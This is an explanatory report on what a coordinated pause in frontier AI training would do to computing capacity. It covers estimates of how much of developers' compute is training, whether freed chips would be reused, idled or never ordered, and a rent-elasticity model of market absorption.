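# What a coordinated pause in frontier AI training does to computing capacity

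## What a pause in frontier training frees up

A pause in frontier AI training is a period in which the companies that build the most capable general AI models stop some or all of the computing that produces new ones. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. They train their models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The chips, data centres, power contracts and bills all remain during a pause.

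A pause's cost and effectiveness depend partly on what happens to the computing capacity it frees up. Leaving that capacity idle is expensive for whoever is paying for it. Using it for other work makes the pause less costly, but that work may be a rival's training run. In either case, the chips are still there when the pause ends.

In a coordinated pause, several frontier developers halt the same specified training at the same time, under an agreement or a rule. No group of developers had publicly done this by early December 2026. Individual companies did pause or postpone training that year, but using those cases to understand a joint pause requires inferring from one company to many.

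### What a frontier developer's computing consists of

Training, in the broad sense, is any computing that produces or improves a model. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large dataset. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. A good part of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce these attempts.

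Frontier developers also use substantial computing for experiments, the smaller runs that help researchers find out which ideas deserve a large one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, found that final training runs took a small share of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Its explanation for OpenAI is that a company at the frontier has many plausible research directions and must use a lot of computing to learn which of them work at scale, while a company further back can learn much of that from the leaders.

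The rest is inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests or do tasks. It serves paying customers, people on free plans, and the developer's own staff.

These uses share machines. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software layer that decides which jobs run on which chips across several cloud providers. A pause at such a company would therefore remove jobs from a shared pool, and would not necessarily leave any one building empty.

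Most of the computing that a pause would free up belongs to companies other than the labs that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic predominantly rent their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, trains in its own data centres in Memphis, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of one of them, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Anthropic will also lease the computing in its own planned data centres from outside partners, who will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, Forlini reports.

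When a tenant stops training, its chips become free for other work, but the tenant may well keep paying for them, and whether it can pass them on to another user depends on its contract.

### What a pause can cover

The narrowest pause halts one large training run. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság reported in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, which appears to be a pause of this kind. Experiments, smaller runs and all inference can continue, so the developer has plenty of its own work for the chips.

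A pause can also halt all training above some threshold, such as an amount of arithmetic per run or a degree of capability in the resulting model. The computing capacity this frees depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. A threshold that covers only final runs frees little, because those runs are a small part of research computing. One that also covers large experiments and further reinforcement learning on existing models could apply to most of what the developer's researchers do.

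A pause can cover some inference as well as training. For example, a rule might forbid staff to use the newest model for research, or forbid anyone to run it with access to outside tools. Such rules free more chips, and they also rule out some of the inference that spare chips could otherwise run. Inference is an obvious use for those chips when a pause covers only training.

### Counting the freed hours

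Freed capacity means the accelerator-hours that would have gone to the halted training had there been no pause, an accelerator-hour being one chip for one hour. Each of those hours either goes unused, goes to other work by the same developer, or goes to somebody else:

freed capacity = idle hours + hours reused by the same developer + hours used by others

The absorbed share is the fraction of the total that finds some other use, by the developer or by anyone else.

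Suppose a developer has set aside 100,000 accelerators for a training run and postpones it by six weeks. That frees 100,000 × 24 × 42 accelerator-hours, or about 101 million. If the developer's own experiments and customer traffic use 60 million of them, and the cloud company that owns the chips rents out another 25 million to other clients, about 16 million hours go unused and the absorbed share is 84%.

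The sum is simple, but it is easy to enter the wrong figures. Suppose the developer moves customer traffic onto the chips from the halted run, then gives up other capacity it had been renting by the month. Its own clusters look full, but the freed hours are now on the machines it returned to the cloud company. Those hours count as used by others if the cloud company finds a new tenant, and as idle if it doesn't. The count therefore has to follow hours across the whole fleet, not just on the chips that were going to do the training.

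Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's amended prospectus that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. According to the prospectus, this computing currently costs significantly more than comparable capacity under the company's multi-year commitments. If a pause left such a company with spare chips, it would have good reason to drop the expensive short-term rentals first.

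The definition also depends on what would have happened without the pause. If the run would have been delayed by a month anyway, because the chips arrived late or the data was not ready, a pause during that month frees no computing capacity. Outsiders can rarely check whether there would have been a delay, and a company that announces a pause has no particular reason to mention it.

This sum should exclude capacity that is never built. If a pause leads a developer to cancel an order for chips due the following year, those chips never exist, so they can't sit idle. The effect of cancelled orders may be larger than everything in the equation, but it comes later and results from different decisions. Adding it to the idle hours would count capacity that nobody paid for as waste.

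### An allocated chip is not always a busy one

A chip assigned to a job can still do very little computation while it waits for data, for results from other chips, or for a restart after a failure. Chips that serve customers also sit idle when there are no requests to process. Engineers measure part of this lost capacity with model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which compares the useful arithmetic a job performs with the chips' theoretical maximum. Epoch AI points out that research and development may perform less arithmetic than the same spending would buy elsewhere, because its utilisation is lower.

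Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large training run uses its chips at 40% of their peak speed and the experiments that replace it use them at 20%. If the experiments fill every accelerator-hour, the absorbed share is 100%, but the chips do only half as much arithmetic. A developer could truthfully report that none of its chips were idle during a pause, even though they did far less computation than before.

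Accelerator-hours are still the better unit for most purposes, because developers reserve chips by the hour and cloud companies sell them that way. But by this measure a chip is "in use" whenever it has a job, so a claim that a cluster is full means only that all its chips have jobs.

### How much computing there is, and who uses it

Epoch AI adds up chips of different makes and ages by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match their computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the conversion uses each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations. The total therefore measures a fleet's maximum computing power rather than its actual output.

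Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year that it took weeks. The full lag between sale and operation may be longer, because a chipmaker can book a sale before the cloud company takes delivery. In its reference scenario, Epoch assumes a lag of one quarter, which puts about 16 million H100e in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A lag of two quarters would reduce that to about 12 million.

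Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 2.25 times a year from a base of about 10 million in March 2025, which works out to roughly 18 million by that December.

The computing capacity of individual developers is harder to estimate. In May 2026 Epoch AI published the following estimates for the five that probably had the most, and warned that these were more tentative than its standard data work.

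| Developer | Estimated use at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100e | OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million H100e or more | An internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts; about 500,000 H100e at one Amazon campus in Indiana |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 H100e | Two data centres in Memphis with about 550,000 H100e, plus smaller sites |
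| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 to 5 million H100e | Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million H100e | Outside estimates of the split between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements |

By these numbers, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. All five together probably used less than half. Much of the rest presumably runs recommendation systems, openly available models, the products of smaller AI companies, and models for images, biology or robotics, though Epoch did not attempt a full breakdown.

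OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the five, but it still involves a good deal of guesswork, because OpenAI published its capacity in megawatts and Epoch AI has to estimate which chips that power runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, weighted by the power each chip draws. If Nvidia sold a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million A100s at 1,000 watts each, Epoch would assign 60 of every 100 new megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s.

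The 1.7 million figure could be too high or too low. Epoch AI estimates that the count would be up to about 30% lower if OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included power for cooling and the rest of the facility as well as the computing equipment. Including the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers might raise the count by 25%, or at most 50%. Whether those chips count as OpenAI's is a matter of judgment. OpenAI shares in the revenue but does not operate them, and a halt to OpenAI's training would not affect them. As a cross-check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16 billion by plausible hourly prices and got a broadly similar result.

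All of this describes the end of 2025, and the fleets have grown quickly since. In September 2026, Epoch AI turned its work on the same five developers into a standing dataset, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In May, it had cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic's computing bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as Forlini reports, to $9.9 billion in the third, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

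The share matters more than the total in determining who could take up freed chips, and it is probably rising too. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would then hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Growth like that may well not last, but while it does, each year of delay increases the computing that a coordinated pause would free relative to the market that would have to absorb it.

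### How much of the computing is training

Knowing a developer's total capacity is not enough to work out how much of it a pause would halt. Anthropic's prospectus contains the most detailed public evidence on this.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to figures from its filing reported by Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Világgazdaság adds that only 27% of the 2026 total went on serving the use that brings in revenue. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is the cost of running Claude for paying customers, as $2.38 billion, and that is 27% of $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware treats 27% as an upper limit, presumably because cost of revenue can include things other than computing.

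The other 73% covered more than training. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, or 7%, leaving at least $5.93 billion, about 66%, for training, research and internal use together. Internal use includes staff running Claude for their own work, which a halt to training would not stop. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing between training, research and serving, so how much of the 66% went to training is unknown.

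Other figures for the training share are quite different, mostly because they count different things. Two very different figures can therefore both be correct for the same company in the same month. Epoch AI got a small fraction for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax by counting only final training runs, while counting all research and development gives most of the bill at Anthropic.

The share of computing spending that goes to training, research and internal use also changes over time. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, these uses made up a little over half of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025, and serving customers took up to 44%. A year later, spending on training, research and internal use had grown about fivefold, while the cost of serving customers had grown 2.3 times. By mid-2026, a 2025 estimate of the share was therefore about 15 percentage points too low, although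 one might have expected the rapid growth in Anthropic's customers to make it too high.

The training share also depends on whose computing is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the chips cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total. The $8.95 billion probably excludes those chips, and if so, counting them would lower the 66% to about 53%. The choice makes an even bigger difference for Google or Meta, because so much of the parent company's computing goes to cloud customers or recommendation systems that a company-wide training share is a poor guide to the share at its frontier laboratory.

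Shares of spending are also an imperfect guide to shares of accelerator-hours. Anthropic's spending on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 was equal to about half of its computing bill for the quarter, but it must have bought a smaller share of the chips, because short-term computing cost more per unit. If a developer ran its customer traffic on expensive short-term capacity and its training on cheaper long-term capacity, training would make up a larger share of its accelerator-hours than of its spending.

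With those cautions, the two sets of numbers can be combined into a rough estimate of what a pause might free. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. If each used between half and two thirds of its computing for research and development, as Anthropic seems to have done, pausing all of that work together would have freed roughly 2.0 to 2.6 million H100e, between an eighth and a sixth of the 16 million operating worldwide. The weakest assumption is that OpenAI and xAI divide their computing as Anthropic does. The figure would be higher if Google and Meta were included, and much lower if the pause covered only final training runs.

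The calculation is firmer for Anthropic alone, because it doesn't require an estimate of chips. Anthropic's training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day, so a six-week halt to all three would have freed about $1.4 billion worth of computing. The company spent more on computing in the third quarter than in the first two combined, and at that rate the same halt would probably free about twice as much.

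## Three answers: the capacity moves, stands idle, or is never built

There are three common answers to what would happen to that much computing. Some people expect it to go to other work. Others expect a good part of it to stand idle until training resumes. A third group thinks the existing chips would stay in use but companies would order fewer new ones. Almost all of these people were discussing ageing chips, a stalled technology, a market crash or a general slowdown rather than a coordinated pause, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to one.

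Much of the public debate dates from September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. According to the Chinese technology commentator 艾 (2026), in *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了*, Amodei was willing to discuss a limit on training computing, among other options. But Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

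The chipmakers and investors who responded in September were therefore talking about a slowdown. Even if they are right that demand for chips would survive one, it might not survive a halt.

### The capacity moves

The argument for this is mostly about money. Somebody has already paid for the chips, or promised to, and running a chip costs little compared with buying it. The owner of a spare chip gains from renting it out at almost any price that covers electricity and upkeep, so the chip keeps running as long as someone will pay that much.

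Nvidia has made a version of this argument about old chips. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, had claimed that AI chips lose their usefulness faster than their owners' accounts assume. A company spokesperson replied by pointing to the secondary market, where chips are reused for inference, scientific computing and other jobs in different kinds of data centre. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports the exchange. It sides with the critics but accepts that Nvidia's logic is sound in principle, because only a few laboratories train frontier models while inference is spread across the whole economy.

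The same logic could apply to a pause, but old chips reach the secondary market gradually, as their owners replace them, whereas a pause would release some of the newest chips all at once. New chips are more attractive to other users, but a sudden glut is harder to find users for.

Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, which designs AI chips for large customers, was the firmest that demand would hold up. When CNBC asked whether the slowdown debate had changed his long-term outlook for AI chips, he replied, "No, not in the least," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). He expected demand to stay strong as AI moves from training into inference and commercial products.

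The reasoning, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) explains in *AI 속도조절론 반박한 브로드컴 CEO "칩 수요 안 꺾여"*, is that even if new models arrive more slowly, chips are still needed to run the existing ones for a growing number of users. Broadcom's AI chip revenue had just reached $16.7 billion in a quarter, up 221% on the year before. The company forecast $115 billion for its 2027 financial year and $230 billion for 2028, and Tan said that customers already wanted more than the 2027 forecast allowed for. But Tan sells the chips, and the forecast sales may not happen. The forecasts also cover all of Broadcom's customers, including any that would take part in a pause.

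There is better evidence about who might rent the freed chips. *How to price a gpu loan*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a shortage of short-term rentals. AI startups and companies that run models for others often want a large cluster for a short time, but most neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, prefer to sign large five-year deals. The startups end up paying more in advance, committing for longer than they want, renting fewer chips, settling for a different type, or waiting a long time for a start date. If a pause put large clusters on the market for a few months, these companies would be obvious customers, but it is unclear whether there are enough of them to fill clusters of that size.

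Some investors even saw an advantage in slowing down because companies would have more time to earn money from the infrastructure they are already building, according to Newsit's *Η Anthropic ζητά «φρένο» στην AI*, a Greek report that relays Bloomberg's coverage. Bloomberg also reported that demand for chips, power and computing still exceeded supply.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has a different reason to welcome the move. Its members want to slow frontier development because they think it could end in catastrophe. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes two main uses for the freed computing: running existing models for paying customers, and research on making AI safe. Some safety research needs a lot of computing, and income from customers would make the slowdown less costly for the companies.

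The group suggests that the US government could set minimum shares for both. In its example, a company would use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it mostly publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group calls its proposals tentative and says it spent less than a week on them. Still, this is probably the clearest case for moving the capacity on purpose, because the rule would specify how the chips are used instead of leaving that to the market.

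Some people who worry about AI fear that a market crash would have the same outcome. They argue that laboratories can cut their spending on training at short notice, but the data centres would remain. Rents would then fall until they barely covered electricity and operations, and anyone still doing research would get cheap computing for as long as the chips last, which is at least three years. With less pressure to release products, these researchers would follow their own curiosity, and some might find new designs that need much less computing and data.

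The argument needs changing for a pause, because researchers at the paused companies would presumably have to stop too. If the pause made computing cheap, it would help researchers outside the agreement, at startups, universities or companies in other countries, including any who wanted to train frontier models. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave a related warning in September that coordination across the industry could give an advantage to open-source AI, Asianet Newsable reports.

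People disagree about whether the capacity would move at all and, separately, about whether moving it would be good. Even those who agree completely on the economics can disagree on the second question.

### The capacity stands idle

The argument that chips would stand idle is that transferring a large training cluster to another user takes a lot of work. The developer has reserved the cluster, often for years, set up the network and software for its own jobs, and secured the site to protect its models. Letting someone else use it means negotiating a lease, removing sensitive data, installing the new user's software, and then restoring the developer's setup when the lease ends.

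These steps matter most if the pause is short. Suppose a developer halts training for six weeks, and it takes three weeks to hand a cluster to a new tenant and one week to get it back. The tenant would have the chips for only two weeks. Few customers would want that, and the developer would risk a late restart for two weeks' rent. It might reasonably leave the chips idle, even if demand for computing is high.

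Holding chips in reserve would be expensive, since even a fraction of Anthropic's $33 million a day is a lot to pay. But a developer that expects to resume training soon may care more about starting on time than about saving money. This is the strongest argument that capacity would stand idle, and it doesn't depend on weak demand.

Security gives it some practical support. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive frontier models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. The restrictions are meant to make it harder for hackers to steal model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. A company that restricts a cluster this tightly is unlikely to rent it to outsiders for a few weeks.

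That only rules out other users, though. Anthropic built the clusters to run its models as well as train them, so it could still use them itself. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that the company also continued smaller-scale research after postponing its next large training run. Neither account reports how many chips were involved or whether any stood idle.

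Financing may also make it harder to move capacity to other uses. SemiAnalysis reports that most lending for AI chips follows a template built on five-year contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract, the tenant pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it, so the owner loses no income when training stops. The tenant has an incentive to find other work for the chips, but it may need permission from the owner, and perhaps from a lender, neither of whom shares that incentive.

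Location is another reason to expect idle capacity. In *Where AI Compute Goes When the Models Stop Getting Better*, a post on his personal blog, Mike Pultz imagines that progress levels off and most of the work becomes inference on specialised chips close to users. He asks what would then happen to training sites such as a two-gigawatt one in rural Louisiana, and guesses that some would become "the abandoned malls of this decade", too remote for anyone to convert. He expects sites near people, fibre and grid capacity to be easy to convert.

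Pultz offers this as a guess, and it describes a permanent change. The remote site would lose its use only after the specialised chips had arrived in large numbers and taken over the work. That is hard to imagine during a six-week pause, and easier during one of several years.

Some people would accept idle chips, or even require them, to make a pause work. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's proposals is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing to run models for outside customers and leave any remaining chips idle. The group sees this as a stopgap and thinks it would leave loopholes. A company might generate training data before the pause and save it for later, and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

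The case for leaving chips idle, even when they could do useful work, starts from the premise that computing is the easiest part of AI development to control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes computing as a significant source of leverage because frontier research, training and inference all need a great deal of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain.

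Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model, so an inspector may have trouble telling whether a busy cluster is serving customers or improving the next model. People who doubt that inspectors can reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work therefore have a reason to prefer that chips be switched off. Some treaty proposals go further and would put the chips under international supervision. The same people also worry about a compute overhang, meaning capacity that builds up during a pause and that developers can turn to training the day it ends. Switching the chips off doesn't solve that problem, because somebody can switch them on again. Solving it would require locking the chips, removing them or limiting new ones.

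### The capacity is never built

A pause could have a large effect even if every existing chip stayed busy. Companies order chips and data centres for the computing they think they will need in a few years. If they expect to train fewer or smaller models, they will probably order less.

In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco names two main drivers of demand for AI computing: better models and wider adoption. It argues that a deliberate slowdown would threaten the first, and with it the infrastructure boom. Hindustan Times' *AI stocks at risk?* follows the possible effects down the supply chain, from Nvidia's AI chips to Micron's memory. It suggests, for example, that Meta might buy fewer new chips from AMD, an Nvidia rival.

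艾 makes the case in more detail, starting with the orders. OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts of computing by 2030. Anthropic signed computing deals worth $517 billion in 11 months, for at least 14.8 gigawatts. Orders like these depend on continued rapid progress. If the companies agreed to cap training, new models would come more slowly and the companies would have less reason to buy the next generation of chips. If they had to prove that a model was safe before going further, they could wait longer before building the next gigawatt cluster.

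According to 艾, Nvidia had already promised to buy $279 billion worth of products from memory makers, 134% more than three months earlier. If its customers ordered less, Nvidia would still owe that money.

Nvidia also helps finance its customers, who then buy its chips. In August 2026 it announced a plan with several large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Sales support Nvidia's share price, and a high share price makes it easier to finance more customers. 艾 points out that each step in this cycle assumes AI companies will keep expanding. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the criticism that this is circular, saying Nvidia checks that the companies it invests in have real contracts with paying customers. 艾 accepts that answer on the finances but thinks it leaves out the possibility that the whole industry slows down.

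There was no sign of this in the order book. 艾 wrote on 14 September that no Nvidia contract had been cancelled. But that was only two days after Amodei's essay, and a customer planning to order less in 2028 would have had no reason to cancel anything yet.

Share prices moved faster. Nvidia fell 3.15% on 14 September, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. Broadcom fell 4.8%, despite Tan's confidence. Some chip stocks recovered their losses during the day. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management said that several large AI stocks had lost between 4% and 8%, which he considered excessive. According to Asianet Newsable, he compared the proposed slowdown to a drop from 200 miles an hour to 195 and said that competition between the companies and with China would prevent a larger one.

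These falls are weaker evidence of a pause's effects than they seem, because a share price reflects both the chance of an event and the damage it would do. A 4% fall could mean that investors were sure of a slowdown that would make the company worth 4% less, or that they saw a one-in-ten chance of one that would make it worth 40% less. Munster's comments suggest that he, at least, did not expect much of a slowdown, so his optimism about AI stocks is little evidence of how a real one would affect them.

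The credit rating agency Fitch had modelled a much worse case. In its stress scenario, published on 11 September and summarised by 艾, the AI investment boom reverses, US shares fall 35% within six months and the US economy shrinks by 1.5% in the second quarter of 2027. A pause in training might not cause such a general reversal of investment, but the scenario gives some idea of how much could depend on chips and buildings that don't exist yet.

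Huang's main response in September was political. During a conference in Los Angeles, he told President Trump by phone that they would not let a slowdown happen. He had also suggested that the alarm about AI's use in cyberattacks was partly a sales pitch, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. Arora called the pacing campaign "a ninja move" and thought it could be a commercial strategy as well as a safety effort. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, questioned whether spending billions on a race for the biggest models was the best sales pitch. If the laboratories have commercial reasons to spend less on training, chip orders could fall even without an agreement.

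Huang also has an economic argument. He has said that Nvidia's target of 70% revenue growth is the limit of what it can supply and that demand is higher, and he expects shortages of memory and advanced packaging to last until 2028. If so, customers are waiting for chips, and when one drops out the next takes its place. Total orders would fall only once no customers were waiting. International Business Times reports that some analysts also think Nvidia is less exposed than other chipmakers because it has been finding customers beyond the few big laboratories.

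Invesco, too, expects the boom to survive. It argues that current models are already useful and that companies will keep copying their abilities into smaller, cheaper models, a process called distillation. Lower prices should then bring in more users and raise demand for computing. Invesco also doubts that the laboratories are serious about slowing down.

Tan was more cautious about the longer term than his September interview suggested. In October he said that demand would exceed supply for at least two more years, but that he did not know what would happen in 2029 or 2030. He added that the boom could cool if businesses adopted AI more slowly or if frontier models stopped improving exponentially, according to The Standard's *Intel and Broadcom chiefs*. A long pause in frontier training would be meant to stop that exponential improvement.

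### Different questions

Tan can hold both views because they concern different years. Much of the wider disagreement also comes from considering different periods. What happens to a cluster this month and how many clusters there will be in three years are different questions, so people may give different answers and both be right.

The time it takes to add computing shows how far apart these questions are. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates for a laboratory that wants more of it:

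| Way of adding computing | Approximate investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
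| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch compiled these figures to explain why growth in computing may slow, but they also help show what a pause could affect, and when. Unless companies cancelled work already under way, data centres they had started before the pause would continue to open for a year or two. The world could therefore have more chips a year into a pause than at the start, even if nobody had placed a new order. During that year, companies would need to find work for the new chips as well as for those freed by the pause.

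The lead time of nearly zero is also limited to rentals of hundreds or low thousands of chips, which cloud companies often offer for weeks or months. A company with enough work to fill a cluster of 100,000 chips might need time to prepare.

All three predictions could come true in the same pause. Suppose half the freed chips have no work in the first week, only a tenth are still idle after three months, and companies cut their orders for delivery two years later by 20%. Someone who looked only at the first week would conclude that pauses waste computing. By the third month, the market would seem to have put most of the freed chips back to work. The number of idle chips at either point would barely reflect the cut in orders.

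When one company pauses alone, a rival that is still training may want its chips. In a coordinated pause, the rival pauses too, so one of the best customers for spare computing becomes another seller of it. Tan and Huang were talking about worldwide demand over several years, and they could be right even if a particular secured cluster sat idle for six weeks. A paused company might still have to pay for that cluster.

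Even people who have the same pause in mind can disagree about what would happen to the computing capacity. They differ on whether users outside the pause would take so many chips at once, at a price that covers the cost of running them. They also differ on whether clusters designed and located for training can do those users' work, and on whether contracts would leave a company free to pass on its spare chips. The answers also depend on how long the pause lasts, since six weeks may be too short to find a new tenant and several years could change what companies build. Finally, they depend on the terms of the pause, which may allow any work except training, allow only certain kinds of work, or require the chips to be switched off.

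## Whether other users would absorb the freed capacity

The owner of a spare chip gains by renting it out at any price above its avoidable cost, which is what the owner would save on electricity and upkeep by switching it off. Chips should therefore stand idle for lack of demand only when the market rent falls below that cost.

Saving a chip for later doesn't help its owner much. Zhu (2026) points out in *Spot Markets for AI Inference* that nobody can store an unused accelerator-hour and sell it another day. Resting a chip may make it last longer, but newer chips will have made the extra hours less valuable by the time the owner uses them.

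### What an owner saves by switching off

Power is the easiest part to estimate. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100e is about 1.1 kilowatts each. If that figure covers only the computing equipment, adding cooling and the rest of the facility could bring it to about 1.6 kilowatts. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one H100e costs 11 to 16 cents an hour. In mid-October 2026, neoclouds were actually renting out H100s for $2.74 an hour, according to an index reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Electricity came to only 4% to 6% of that rent.

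One estimate from online discussions of a possible AI slowdown is that data centres would start to go idle when rents fell to 20% or 30% of the level that repays the investment. The reasoning is that running a data centre over its lifetime adds only 10% to 20% to the cost of building and equipping it.

A rough check on the H100 supports this. The card alone cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a page from Spheron, which rents out GPUs. If the server, the network and a share of the building bring the total to $50,000 (an assumption), the owner needs $1.14 an hour over five years of constant use to recover that, before interest. Electricity adds another 10% to 14%. The estimated idling point would then be 23 to 34 cents an hour, enough to cover electricity and some repairs and technicians' time. October's rents were more than twice the repayment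 level, so the idling point is only 8% to 12% of those rents.

Operators' accounts give a much higher ceiling. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the neocloud Nebius had revenue of $582.3 million in the second quarter of 2026 and adjusted earnings of $236.2 million before interest, tax and depreciation. Its costs excluding these items were about 59% of revenue. Those costs include engineers, sales staff and offices, which Nebius would still pay for if it switched off a rack of chips, so the avoidable cost is probably much closer to the electricity bill than to 59% of revenue. For a worked example, 25% of the old rent is a cautious figure.

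### Clearing the market with a fixed number of chips

Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If a coordinated pause freed 4 million of them, all other uses, including the paused developers' own inference, would have to grow by a third, from 12 million to 16 million, to keep every chip busy. Four million is a large assumption, since the rough estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together is 2.0 to 2.6 million.

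How far rents must fall to bring that about depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut of 1% leads people to use about 1% more. At 0.5 they use only half a percent more. If the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, the rent at which all 16 million chips find users is:

new rent ÷ old rent = (12 ÷ 16)^(1/*e*) = (3/4)^(1/*e*)

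| Elasticity | Rent needed to fill every chip, as a share of the old rent | Share of the freed 4 million in use if owners switch off below 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | All |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | All |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | All |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 45% |

Chips start to go idle when the elasticity of demand for computing is below about 0.21. Economists call demand inelastic when its elasticity is below 1, so other users could take up all the freed chips even if their demand were quite inelastic.

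The threshold depends on the avoidable cost and on how much capacity the pause frees. It falls to about 0.12 if the avoidable cost is 10% of the old rent, and rises to about 0.55 if that cost is 59%, as in the extreme reading of Nebius's accounts. It falls to 0.13 if the pause frees 2.6 million H100e instead of 4 million, and rises to 0.5 if the pause frees half the world's stock. The last case may become more relevant if OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their share of the world's computing.

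The assumption of constant elasticity matters even more. It implies that someone will always use more computing if it gets cheap enough, but people might run out of useful things to do with it. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) instead assumes that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, falls by the same amount for each additional token sold. Under that assumption, people would use only a limited number of tokens even if they were free.

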